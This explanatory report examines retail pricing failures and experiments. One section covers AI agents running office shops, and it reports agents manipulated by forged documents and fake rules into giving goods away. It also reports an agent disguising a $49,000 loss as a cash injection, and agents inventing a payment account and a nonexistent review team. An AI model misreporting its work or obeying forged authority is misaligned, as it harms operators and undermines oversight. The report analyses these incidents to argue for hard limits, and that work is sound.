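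The penny sales could also have distorted later forecasts. The Independent's *Amazon 1p glitch* quotes a shopper who bought an incense holder without needing one. A seller who left that hour in the sales data would have recorded a surge that didn't reflect demand at normal prices.

### An AI agent with a fridge to run

Some of the most detailed recent accounts of pricing failures come from shops run by AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions. In 2025 Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office, in partnership with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment.

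The agent, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius, had far more authority than Zalando's software. It decided what to stock, what to charge and when to reorder. It could change prices at the checkout and negotiate with customers on the workplace messaging service Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge and acted as the wholesaler.

The shop lost money. Employees started ordering tungsten cubes as a joke, and the agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when the agent bought a large batch of cubes and sold them below cost. The agent also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit.

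Customers soon talked the agent into issuing discount codes, and then into reducing prices it had already quoted. It also offered 25 per cent off to Anthropic employees, who by one employee's estimate were 99 per cent of the customers, so the discount was in effect a general price cut. For example, an item that cost $10 and had a 25 per cent markup would sell for $12.50, but the discount would reduce that to about $9.38, less than the item cost.

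When an employee questioned its discount codes, the agent announced that it would abolish them, but it was offering them again within days. It relied on notes for memory because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once. Its records could also contain basic errors, and for a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

### Fifty thousand dollars of credit

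Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven such machines, in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from Andon Labs.

The worst pricing error began when one agent launched a "Happy Hour" that priced everything at $1, including special orders. One customer added a Tesla Cybertruck to an order. Another wanted to pay now and collect goods later, so the agent offered $50 of credit for $1. A third customer then asked for 1,000 of these credits for $1,000. The agent first calculated this as $1,000 of credit, but agreed to $50,000 after the customer asked it to recalculate.

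The agent had been persuaded to offer a bad price, and it then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the new credit. Andon Labs puts the direct loss at $49,000, but the agent's next financial report hid part of it by listing the $1,000 as a "major cash injection".

The same report estimated that the Happy Hour orders would cost about $493,000 to supply, against $40 in revenue. The agent sent the report to Andon Labs only after someone asked whether the promotion was affordable. It eventually cancelled the orders, so most of the loss was probably never incurred.

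Human approval worked better in another incident. Someone copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and convinced an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went through, because a person still had to approve the final purchase. A shop this small makes few expensive purchases, so a reviewer has time to check each one, unlike a manager with thousands of discounts to approve.

In another case from Andon Labs, an employee asked an agent who made sure that prices were fair. The agent described a four-person pricing and finance team, gave names, and said that at least two of them reviewed every change, but none of these people existed. A retailer that wants to know whether people reviewed a price should therefore check the approval log instead of asking the agent.

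### Better models, tools and procedures

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the shop's second phase, in which Anthropic upgraded the agent to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and gave it software to track customers and orders. The inventory system now always showed what each item had cost. Payment links let the agent collect money before ordering, though it still had to check with a person before buying.

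Forcing the agent to follow procedures was among the most useful changes. Before quoting for a new product, it had to research the price and delivery time. It then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

A second agent, which Anthropic made the shop's chief executive, was less successful. Its rules included a minimum margin of 50 per cent. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite this agent.

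Both agents ran on the same model, so they tended to miss the same problems. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, neither objected. Another employee had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. PepsiCo's reviewers face a similar problem when the screen they use to check a price relies on the model that recommended it.

Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period, and employees were starting to tire of pushing for deals. The second phase therefore shows that the setup as a whole improved, but not how much each change contributed.

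### Seventy journalists and a forged board decision

In November 2025 Anthropic let the Wall Street Journal's newsroom try both versions of its vending machine agent. Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine* reports that the agent started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase on its own. To Vima republished the account by Joanna Stern, the journalist who stocked the machine.

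With only a few people in the chat, the older version kept to its rules. Its resistance weakened after nearly 70 journalists joined. One spent more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, until it announced a day of free goods. A colleague then cited a fake company rule and told it to stop charging, and every price dropped to zero. The agent was soon more than $1,000 in the red, having also bought a PlayStation 5 and given it away. (The newsroom returned the console.)

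The newer version, which had a second agent as chief executive, refused price cuts for a while. Then the first journalist produced a forged company document and forged board minutes suspending the chief executive's authority. Both agents accepted them, and everything was free again.

The $80 limit didn't prevent the giveaways because it applied to what the agent bought, not what it charged. A minimum price would have prevented them if the checkout enforced it and nobody could change it through the chat. An instruction to the agent is a much weaker safeguard. Andon Labs reports that its agents often gave discounts after it had explicitly told them not to.

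Journalists trying to break the system were a harsher test than ordinary customers. Anthropic also said that the model had fewer safeguards than the public versions of Claude, and that a long chat history may have made it lose track of its goals. But a large online shop would attract some people just as persistent, and one successful trick can spread quickly.

### From vending machines to whole shops

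By June 2026, about 25 Fortune editors and reporters had tested an agent from Andon Labs by asking it to buy supplies for a conference (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). The agent rejected a fake letter on hotel letterhead that named senior staff. But when dozens of requests arrived together, it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't. It ordered everything the night before the event, and the goods only just arrived in time.

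Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune that he doubted people could run a vending machine much better than the agents. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of a company post, reports that the best models could run one at a profit by the end of 2025. Petersson's company now offers software for running businesses with agents, so he has an interest in the claim, though it fits the improvement at Anthropic's shop.

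Larger shops have been harder for AI agents to run. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market in San Francisco under an agent called Luna. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes Luna as handling stock, prices, hiring and suppliers. Five months later, about $60,000 of the shop's initial $100,000 remained, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Rent and wages account for part of the losses, so the losses don't measure how well Luna sets prices.

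The shop's products have no price tags, which removes a useful human check. In an ordinary shop, a cashier or customer may notice that the price at the till differs from the one on the shelf, but here there is no shelf price to compare. SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) reports that staff apparently don't know what everything costs. The SFGate reporter couldn't buy a drink from the clerk and had to order it from Luna by telephone.

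Luna's discounts have also been inconsistent. According to RetailWire, it gave a customer a free sweatshirt in return for a promised YouTube video, but refused a similar offer from an NBC News reporter who wanted a candle. Either decision could be defended, but shoppers can't predict which they will get. Record-keeping has also remained a problem. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, after forgetting the staff policy it had written.

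At the company's café in Stockholm, most of the mistakes staff caught involved stock. Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026) reports that the agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed its oddest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf. They could spot these errors when the boxes arrived, but a delivery wouldn't reveal a price that was 10 per cent too high. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that in its first weeks the café took more than $5,700 in sales, while its remaining budget fell below $5,000.

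Andon Labs ran the latest trial, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, with the newest models. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. All 15 businesses lost money over 77 hours, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales.

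That result is weak evidence about pricing. Many sound businesses lose money in their first three days, when they have paid for advertising but have few customers. Ranking by profit over such a short period also favours agents that spend very little. The businesses sold services such as funeral programmes and translations, and the choice of product may have mattered more than the price.

### Which limits would have helped

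The sellers' fixed rules failed because a limit was missing or didn't work. The agents often lacked limits too, but they also kept unreliable records, and customers could argue with them. A price floor at unit cost would have prevented only some of these failures.

| Failure | Would a floor at unit cost have stopped it? | Another useful limit |
|---|---|---|
| Biology book above $23 million | No | A price cap on either listing |
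| Penny listings on Amazon | Yes, if a separate program enforced it | A hold on dispatch |
| Tungsten cubes sold at a loss | Yes, with correct cost records | A required cost check before each quote |
| $50,000 of credit for $1,000 | Only if it also covered credit | No credit until payment arrives |
| Free goods after forged documents | Yes, if the chat couldn't change it | Approval through a verified account |
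| Payments to an invented account | No | Payment details fixed in the checkout |
| Purchases recorded before they were made | No | Records taken directly from the supplier |

Fixed rules are also easier to repair with confidence than an AI agent. Anyone who knows the two multipliers can calculate that a $200 cap will hold, and the same inputs will produce the same prices each time. An agent that rejects one forged letter may accept a better one, or the same one after a longer conversation. Retailers therefore have more reason to put an agent's limits in separate software, where they don't depend on how the agent responds to a customer.

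Better models have reduced the agents' errors, but a model that is harder to fool still needs accurate data about stock, costs and payments. In the Fortune trial, for example, the agent resisted the forgery but still recorded purchases it hadn't made.

### Failures and near misses that nobody counts

Case reports don't show how common accidents are, because they don't record how many retailers ran similar software without trouble. Ten reported accidents in a year would mean a rate of 1 per cent among 1,000 retailers but 0.01 per cent among 100,000. Case reports also overrepresent spectacular errors. A book priced at $23 million attracts attention, while a product priced at $12 instead of $13 can lose money for months without anyone writing about it.

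Andon Labs comes closest to having the data needed to calculate a failure rate. It reports that people usually tried to trick the agents several times a day at every site, and it monitored almost all customer conversations. But it published examples rather than counts of attempts and successes. Even a full count would not represent a typical shop, because the agents served offices where many people enjoyed testing AI.

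Accidents that limits prevented are even harder to find. If bordeebook had capped its price at $200, Eisen would have had nothing to write about. The $5 MacBooks are a rare exception, known because Andon Labs was looking for failures and chose to publish them. An ordinary retailer has little reason to disclose that its software nearly sold laptops for $5.

Retailers could collect this evidence themselves by recording every price that a limit blocks. Someone would still have to judge which of those prices were mistakes, because Zalando's experiments suggest that its guardrails sometimes block profitable discounts.

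## What price experiments show about margins

Retailers accept the risk of such failures because they expect pricing software to earn them more in ordinary weeks. Published tests at four retailers found gains of about 6 to 11 per cent, but three of them measured revenue instead of profit.

### Tests at four retailers

Caro and Gallien ran the Zara pilot mentioned earlier, using clearance stock from autumn and winter 2008 (*Clearance Pricing Optimization for a Fast-Fashion Retailer*, 2011). Ferreira, Lee and Simchi-Levi worked with Rue La La, a discount fashion site (*Analytics for an Online Retailer*, 2015). Fisher, Gallino and Li worked with a large Chinese online retailer (*Competition-Based Dynamic Pricing in Online Retailing*, 2016). The newest results come from Zalando, where Birr and colleagues pooled the 23 tests of the sales-campaign system described earlier.

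| Retailer | What the test covered | Length | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zara | Women's clearance clothing in Belgium and Ireland | January to March 2009 | Revenue +5.8% |
| Rue La La | About 6,000 styles | January to May 2014 | Revenue +9.7% |
| Chinese online retailer | 15 baby bottles | Five weeks | Revenue +11% |
| Zalando | Sales campaigns in 12 countries | 4 to 10 days per test, 2023–24 | Profit +6.0% |

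At Zara, the software suggested prices for classic designs in Belgium and for younger fashion in Ireland, while managers priced everything else as before. Caro and Gallien measured revenue as a share of what the stock would have earned at full price. They compared the gap between the two kinds of clothing in each country with the same gap in the rest of Western Europe. By this comparison, the clothes with software-suggested prices did better by 2.7 percentage points in Belgium and 2.6 in Ireland.

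The same calculation for 2007, before Zara had the software, should have shown no difference, but the same clothes did 1.7 points worse in Belgium and 2.3 points better in Ireland. If Zara had run the pilot only in Ireland, it might have credited the software with an advantage that already existed. Averaging the two countries largely cancels these local differences, leaving 0.3 points in 2007 compared with about 2.65 in the pilot.

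The published 5.8 per cent is slightly high because it excludes an Irish product group for which managers had often rejected the software's prices. Including that group gives about 5.3 per cent. Zara's pricing committee and country managers had the final say throughout, so the pilot measured the effect of the software when people could overrule it.

Rue La La's software could raise prices by up to $15 or 15 per cent, whichever was greater, but could not lower them. Revenue rose by an estimated 23.8 per cent on the most expensive styles and fell by 3.4 per cent on the cheapest, where an extra $15 is easy to notice. Based on these results, the company cut the limit to $5 for styles under $50.

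The overall estimate for Rue La La is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from zero to 20.2 per cent. Ferreira and colleagues also chose which sets of competing styles got the higher prices, rather than assigning them at random, though they tried to keep the two groups similar. They estimate that simply raising prices on styles forecast to sell out would have produced about 30 per cent of the gain.

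The baby-bottle test had a more careful design but covered very few products. Fisher and colleagues divided the bottles into two groups by the age of baby they suited, since parents rarely substitute between ages, and alternated the software between the groups. They compared the results with those from two distant regions whose managers didn't know about the test. The software responded to rivals' current prices but didn't predict how rivals would react to its prices, and five weeks may be too short to see those reactions.

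### From revenue to margin

The same revenue gain can have very different effects on margins. Suppose a dress costs a retailer $70 and its price rises from $100 to $110 without reducing sales. Revenue rises by 10 per cent, but profit per dress rises by a third, from $30 to $40. Something like this may have happened at Rue La La, where higher prices had no clear effect on sales of most styles.

The Chinese retailer, by contrast, required the software to keep the category's margin above a target. The percentage margin stayed about the same, so total gross profit probably grew roughly in line with revenue. Zara had already paid for its clearance stock, so most of its extra revenue would have been profit.

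Zalando measured profit directly and found a 6 per cent gain, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.8 to 11.0 per cent. Neither revenue nor the number of items sold changed significantly. The pooled 6 per cent figure is a better guide to what the system would earn elsewhere than the 16.7 per cent gain in Germany that Birr and colleagues highlight, because the best result among many tests is usually partly due to luck.

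*Personalized Promotions in Practice* (2025), a study of coupons, reports that a new algorithm for choosing each customer's discount raised a retailer's contribution margin by 5.6 per cent. The researchers adjusted the new algorithm daily to match the old one's promotional budget, so the gain didn't come from spending less on coupons. Because the study compared two algorithms, it doesn't estimate how much the retailer gained by using an algorithm at all.

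According to the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, Instacart claims that its pricing tool Eversight can increase a grocer's sales by 1 to 3 per cent and its "incremental margins" by 2 to 5 per cent. The group explains incremental margins as the extra profit from each additional sale. If a grocer makes 50 cents on an extra jar of sauce, a 2 to 5 per cent improvement would add 1 to 2.5 cents.

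This is a seller's claim, and Groundwork Collaborative cites no test to support it. The gains are small enough to be plausible, but small gains are the hardest to verify. Zalando's estimate from 23 tests was uncertain by about five percentage points either way. A retailer would need about 150 tests of similar quality to distinguish a 2 per cent gain from zero.

Published results probably also overstate the typical gain, because companies have more reason to publicise successes than failures. Zalando's account of the discounts it rejected for slow-selling articles is an exception.

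### Why sales records give the wrong price sensitivity

Most retailers use past sales, rather than 23 experiments, to estimate how customers respond to price. Bray, Sanders and Stamatopoulos (2024) tested this method at a grocery chain in the US Midwest in *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Cannot Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities*. They worked with Eversight, which Instacart bought in 2022.

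Over 35 weeks, the chain charged 389,890 random prices for 409 products in 82 stores. A new price was typically the previous one multiplied by a random number between 0.8 and 1.2. Another 34 stores, in a different market, set prices as usual. The researchers estimated elasticities before and during the experiment, leaving out the weeks in 2020 because of the pandemic.

| Average price elasticity | Before the experiment | During the experiment |
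|---|---|---|
| 82 test stores | −2.05 | −0.34 |
| 34 other stores | −1.63 | −1.97 |

Estimated price sensitivity in the test stores fell sharply as soon as prices were random, more likely because the earlier estimates were wrong than because shoppers had changed. With an elasticity of −1.97, a 10 per cent price rise cuts sales by about 17 per cent and revenue by 9 per cent. With −0.34, it cuts sales by about 3 per cent and raises revenue by more than 6 per cent.

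Ordinary records can mislead in this way because shops often make other changes when they cut a price. If a store moves pasta sauce to eye level in the same week as a discount, the records make the discount look more effective than it was. Adjusting for promotions brought the estimate in the 34 stores down to −1.08, still more than three times the experimental figure of −0.32 under the same adjustment. Bray and colleagues also tried wholesale prices, earlier prices and several other standard corrections, but none reliably closed the gap, and they say they can't fully explain it.

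Correcting the elasticity wouldn't necessarily improve the software's prices. The margin rule from the first section gives an impossible best margin of 294 per cent of the price for an elasticity of −0.34. When elasticity is between zero and −1, raising the price always increases the profit from that product, so software that priced each product separately would keep raising prices until it hit a guardrail.

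The chain may have had good reasons to charge less. Cheap pasta can bring in shoppers who then buy other groceries, and a customer annoyed by the price of cheese may take all their shopping elsewhere. Bray and colleagues suggest both explanations but didn't test them. If the explanations are right, a manager who overrules a price rise on pasta that looks profitable may be protecting sales that the software doesn't count.

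The experiment covered only one chain and nine categories, including cheese, pasta and sweets, and most of the random prices lasted no more than a few weeks. But a large grocery experiment published in 1994 had a similar result, with an elasticity of about −0.33, compared with −1.06 from ordinary records. Bray and colleagues also say that other researchers have told them they discarded similar findings because such results would be hard to publish.

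In the second part of the experiment, Eversight also set what it believed were profit-maximising prices for each category, in 50 of the 82 stores at a time. The researchers excluded these prices because they weren't random and nobody outside the company knew how it had generated them. The paper therefore doesn't test Eversight's advertised gains, even though the company helped to run the experiment.

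### When a discounted product takes sales from its neighbour

In price experiments, online retailers usually randomly assign products, not customers, to two groups, since they don't want to show two people different prices for the same item. If customers switch between products in the two groups, each group affects the other's results, a problem statisticians call interference.

Suppose two similar products each cost the retailer $6 and sell 100 units a week at $13. The retailer cuts the price of the first to $12 as a test. The first product gains 30 sales, but 20 of them are to customers who would otherwise have bought the second.

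| | First product | Second product | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at $13 | 100 units | 100 units | $1,400 |
| Test: only the first at $12 | 130 units | 80 units | $1,340 |
| Both at $12 | 110 units | 110 units | $1,320 |

The test shows a gap of 50 units between the discounted product and the other one. But if the retailer discounts both, nobody has a reason to switch. Each product gains only the ten customers who wouldn't otherwise have bought either, so the test exaggerates the effect fivefold.

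The profit comparison is worse because it makes a loss look like a gain. During the test, the discounted product earns $780 and the other $560, so the discount appears to be worth $220 a week, but discounting both products would cost the retailer $80 a week. Interference also makes price rises look more harmful than they are, since some customers who stop buying the more expensive product buy the other one instead.

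In *Interference Produces False-Positive Pricing Experiments*, Roemheld and Rao (2024) simulated a shop with 10,000 products and found that interference between products could make an effect look up to twice as large as it was. They also compared two ways of testing the same pricing change at Zalando. When they randomised individual products, the estimated effects were 61 per cent in one country and 62 per cent in another. When they randomised groups of similar products, the estimates fell to 41 and 35 per cent. The two tests ran one after the other, so timing might explain a little of the difference.

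Amazon has the same problem. In one of its tests, a simple comparison suggested that a new pricing policy increased sales by 1,420 units a day. In *Science of price experimentation at Amazon*, Cooprider and Nassiri (2023) estimated the direct effect at 936 units a day, with a wide margin of error. They also estimated that the policy took about 404 sales a day from related products still under the old policy.

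Interference can't explain the grocery result, because customers who switch between products make demand for each one look more sensitive to price. If the grocer raised all its pasta prices together, shoppers would probably react even less than the −0.34 for individual products suggests.

### What a reviewer inherits from the dashboard

People who oversee pricing software usually judge it by the figures on its dashboard, which can contain both kinds of error. If the dashboard calculates expected sales from past records, a reviewer at the grocery chain would see a forecast that a sensible price rise will drive customers away. If it compares discounted products with undiscounted ones, a reviewer in the two-product example would see an apparent gain of $220 every week and approve more discounts. The reviewer could spot the problem in the total for both products, which fell from $1,400 to $1,340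 as soon as the test began.

Profit forecasts can mislead even when the demand model seems accurate. Birr and colleagues simulated two demand models with almost the same forecast error and used each to choose discounts. They compared the results with those of a model given the true demand. The first model predicted short-term profit 15 per cent above this benchmark, but its discounts produced profit 7 per cent below it. The second predicted profit 6 per cent below the benchmark, and its discounts produced profit 8 per cent below it.

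A manager who compared the two predictions would therefore expect about 22 per cent more short-term profit from the first model, when the real advantage was less than 2 per cent. Long-term profit, which the software was designed to maximise, hardly differed. Part of the problem is that an optimiser selects the discount with the highest predicted profit, so it tends to select discounts for which the forecast is too high.

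Reviewers therefore need a comparison that doesn't depend on the software's own predictions. *ACT, WAIT, or EXPERIMENT* (2026) proposes a governance framework for price optimisation that allows holding back from a decision. Its results come from simulated data, apart from two checks on old records from the grocery chain Dominick's, so they aren't evidence of what a retailer would earn.

### Holdouts, clusters and longer tests

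The simplest independent comparison is a holdout group, a set of products or stores that the retailer keeps on the old pricing method after introducing the software. The retailer can measure the software's effect every month instead of relying on one launch test. If the software raises profit by 6 per cent, a holdout covering 5 per cent of the business costs about 0.3 per cent of profit. Staff also have to maintain the old method, and if they neglect it, the software will look better than it is.

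Holding out individual products doesn't prevent interference. The undiscounted product in the example was effectively a holdout, and the discount looked better because it drew customers away from that product. Cluster randomisation reduces this problem by putting similar products in the same group, as Zalando did when it blocked its managers' overrides. Both products in the example would then get the discount, and the retailer would compare them with a different pair that shoppers don't see as alternatives to them.

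Clustering makes estimates less precise, because a retailer has far fewer clusters than products. In simulations based on past Amazon experiments, Cooprider and Nassiri found that clustering reduced bias by 30 per cent on average but doubled the standard deviation of the estimates, so a retailer would need roughly four times as much data to compensate. In one simulated case, the true effect was 38.9. The ordinary test gave an estimate of 51.2, and the clustered test gave 31.2 with a standard error of 15.4. The clustered estimate was closer to the true effect but much less certain.

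Clustering also makes real effects easier to miss. For one Amazon experiment, the researchers calculated that an ordinary test would detect a 10 per cent effect about 66 per cent of the time. With clusters, it fell to between 37 and 50 per cent, depending on the method.

Clusters also do not separate customers completely. Roemheld and Rao clustered products that shoppers tended to view in the same visit, but even with large clusters, one in three customers saw products from both experimental groups. Someone looking for a fleece, for example, may buy discounted sunglasses instead. *Two-Sided Prioritized Ranking* (2025) warns that badly drawn clusters bring back the interference they were meant to remove.

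Amazon recovers some precision with a crossover design, in which two groups of products swap pricing methods halfway through. Each product is then compared with itself, which reduces standard errors by about 40 to 50 per cent. But a low price this week can affect next week's sales, for example by moving a product up the search results. Amazon therefore discards the first week of each half, which is a third of the data in a six-week test.

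Longer tests can show whether a gain lasts, although costs, fashions and the software may change during the test. Even a year-long test can miss lost customers if it compares products within one shop. Suppose high prices on half the range drive away 5 per cent of customers. Those customers also stop buying the other half, so sales fall by about the same proportion in both groups and the comparison doesn't show the loss.

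To detect that loss, a retailer has to compare whole stores or regions whose customers don't overlap, as Fisher and colleagues did with regions 800 to 1,000 miles apart. Few retailers have many such regions. With only two or three, an ordinary local difference can look like an effect of the software, as it would have in Ireland in 2007.

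## Audits of customer harm and the legal response

Retailers use price experiments to measure how sales and profit change on average. Shoppers see only the price on their own screen, so they can't tell whether someone else would pay less. In September 2025 Groundwork Collaborative worked with the consumer organisation Consumer Reports and the non-profit news outlet More Perfect Union to compare many shoppers' screens. They found that Instacart was showing people different prices for the same groceries in the same shop at the same time.

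### How the Instacart audit worked

The researchers ran five tests, four by video call and one in a conference room in Washington, DC. Each test covered one Safeway or Target store. Shoppers added the same 18 to 20 items to their Instacart baskets together, took screenshots of the prices and stopped before paying. They chose pickup or, for Target, entered the store's own address, so that delivery to different homes couldn't explain the differences in price.

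Of the 437 people who reported prices, 193 sent usable screenshots. Many of the others had missed an item, chosen the wrong size or picked the wrong store. Leaving these people out makes the result more reliable, because the price of a larger box of cereal could be mistaken for a higher price for the same box.

Instacart showed 74 per cent of the items at more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13 per cent above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23 per cent. At one Washington Safeway, a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper.

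The price gaps between whole baskets were smaller than those for single items, because a shopper could get a high price for one item and a low price for another. One shopper with the cheapest basket in a test saw the highest prices for peanut butter and carrots.

| Shop | Lowest basket total | Highest basket total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeway, Seattle | $114.34 | $123.93 | 8.4% |
| Safeway, Washington (first) | $116.40 | $121.60 | 4.5% |
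| Safeway, Washington (second) | $105.08 | $109.80 | 4.5% |
| Target, North Canton | $84.43 | $90.47 | 7.2% |
| Target, Saint Paul | $81.24 | $86.78 | 6.8% |

Groundwork Collaborative reports an average gap of about 7 per cent. The totals it published give an average of 6.3 per cent, perhaps because it weighted some tests more heavily or didn't list every total.

Shoppers fell into groups, and everyone within a group saw the same price for each item. Nearly everyone in the Saint Paul test belonged to one of seven such groups. In a smaller check in November, 88 volunteers looked up two products at 15 retailers and found similar price differences at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts.

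Some shoppers saw different discounts on the same final price. Everyone at one Washington Safeway could buy a bottle of ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.29 for some and as much as $5.59 for others. Nobody paid more as a direct result, but the offer looked like a better bargain to shoppers who saw a higher original price.

### Why $1,200 a year is not a measured loss

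Groundwork Collaborative estimates that differences of this size could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year. It calculated this as 7 per cent of the $17,424 a year that Instacart estimates four adults spend on groceries.

The $1,200 is how much more a household would spend in a year if it always got the most expensive basket than if it always got the cheapest. The shoppers in the audit didn't buy the groceries, and the researchers didn't follow anyone's spending over a year.

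If Instacart assigned a household's prices at random for each order, the household would sometimes get a higher total and sometimes a lower one. At the North Canton Target, nearly 63 per cent of shoppers saw one of the two lowest totals, 21 per cent saw $87.91 and 13 per cent saw $90.47. The average was about $86, or 2 per cent above the lowest total. On the same yearly budget, a 2 per cent difference would be about $350.

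Even the $350 is a loss only if the shop would have charged everyone the lowest price without the tests. At the Seattle Safeway, 62 per cent of shoppers saw a box of crackers at $4.89, and the rest saw lower prices, starting at $3.99. The test gave 38 per cent of shoppers a discount if the ordinary price was $4.89, but overcharged 92 per cent if it was $3.99. The audit has no record of what Instacart would have charged without a test, so it can't show which case is correct.

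Some households could still have lost much more than the average. Each test captured a single moment, so it can't show whether people in a group charged higher prices stayed in it for one order or for months.

### Were the prices personal?

The researchers found no statistically meaningful differences in price by shoppers' age, race, gender or income. Past use of Instacart didn't predict prices either, although they collected data on it only in the Target tests. With 193 people spread over five baskets, the audit could have missed a small effect, and the volunteers weren't representative of the US population.

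The result fits Instacart's explanation to Groundwork Collaborative that it assigned customers to price tests at random, by product category and location, without using personal or demographic data. Ten retailers took part, and Instacart said "most customers see the standard price". It also said that food brands that advertise on its platform may use data on customers' behaviour to decide who gets a discount.

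Random prices are less troubling than prices that target people who look desperate or rich, but they can be hard for a manager to notice. Suppose a shop that normally charges $13 for a product shows $12 to half its customers and $14 to the other half. The first half buys 40 units and the second buys 30, so the shop still sells 70. The average price paid falls from $13 to $12.86, and profit from $490 to $480. A manager who checks only these averages and totals would have little reason to worry, although half the customers see a price nearly 17 per cent higher than the other half. To notice the difference, the manager would need the highest and lowest prices the system showed for each product at the same moment.

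Nobody at Target could have approved the prices in the Target tests, and even a careful review of every price at Target would have missed the differences. Target told Groundwork Collaborative that it had no business relationship with Instacart and didn't control the prices on Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added a charge for its own costs, and had been testing how large that charge should be.

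Instacart had already ended the Target tests when the audit came out on 9 December. On 22 December it stopped the price tests that grocers ran on its platform, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. Grocers and brands can still test different promotions on different customers, so two shoppers may pay different amounts for the same item if only one receives a $1 coupon.

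Retailers can measure price sensitivity without showing different prices to people in the same store at the same time. In the grocery experiment that Instacart's subsidiary Eversight helped to run, prices varied randomly only between stores and over time.

### Electronic labels and surge pricing

None of the five shops in the audit had electronic shelf labels. These labels show everyone at the shelf the same price, so they raise a different concern. Critics fear shops will use them for surge pricing, such as charging more for ice cream on a hot afternoon.

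Bray, Sanders and Stamatopoulos, who ran the grocery experiment, found almost no sign of surge pricing at a US grocery chain. UC San Diego's *New Research Debunks Fears of Supermarket Surge Pricing with Electronic Shelf Labels* (2025) reports that they used more than 180 million observations from 114 stores in four states. The stores installed electronic shelf labels gradually between October 2022 and mid-2024. According to Packaging Insights' *Electronic shelf labels support consumers, debunking surge pricing claims, finds study*, they counted a surge when a price rose for at most seven days and then fell again, excluding promotions.

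Before the labels arrived, about 0.005 per cent of products showed a surge on a given day, and afterwards the share was 0.0006 percentage points higher. In a shop with 20,000 products, that would be a rise from 1 product a day to about 1.12. UC San Diego misprints the later share as 0.0006 per cent, but Jacobs gives the change correctly in *New study finds little evidence of surge pricing*.

The study is good evidence that installing labels didn't lead this chain to adopt surge pricing, but weaker evidence about what a chain might do later. The researchers found that prices changed across the whole chain and not in response to local demand or weather. A chain that wants the same prices everywhere can't make full use of electronic labels while some of its stores still have paper ones, so the most informative period began only in mid-2024. The study's definition of surge pricing also excludes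 increases lasting longer than a week.

In *Digital Shelf Labels*, Stamatopoulos argues that surge pricing would be irrational for grocers because they want customers to keep coming back. His earlier research in the UK found that shops used digital shelf labels for markdowns, which sold surplus stock and reduced waste. His argument about surge pricing is plausible for a supermarket with rivals nearby, but weaker for the only shop in a small town.

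Surge pricing would be easier for a reviewer to catch than Instacart's tests. The shop charges everyone the same price at any moment, so a list of the day's price changes would show, for example, that the price of ice cream rose at noon and fell at six. The reviewer would need that list because the week's average price might barely change.

### A price that changed at the shop door

California prosecutors accused Target of using geofencing, which detects when a phone enters or leaves an area, to show customers higher prices in its app once they were inside a store. Target paid $5 million to settle. A settlement doesn't establish how many people paid more or how much they lost, so the $5 million isn't an estimate of the harm.

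Two people could each approve a sensible price and still produce this result. One team might price a television at $500 online to match an internet rival, while another prices it at $600 in the shop to cover rent and staff. Many retailers charge different prices online and in shops. The problem arises when a customer sees $500 on the app at home, drives to the shop, and finds that the app now shows $600. Neither team would notice this from its own price list or margin. Someone would have to check the same product on the same phone, first outside the shop and then inside.

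### Petrol stations whose software met other software

Pricing software can harm customers even when they all pay the same price. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where such software became widely available in 2017.

Stations don't announce when they start using pricing algorithms, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in each station's behavior. They measured how often it changed prices, how quickly it responded to rivals, how strongly it reacted to oil prices, and how strongly it reacted to local weather. If at least two of these four measures changed most sharply within four weeks of each other, they classified the station as a user. About a fifth of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

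Stations that adopt software may differ from other stations in ways that also affect their margins, so the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. They used the brand's share because headquarters may help pay for the software. This method is better than a simple comparison, but its estimate of the software's effect could still include the effect of something else a brand did at the same time.

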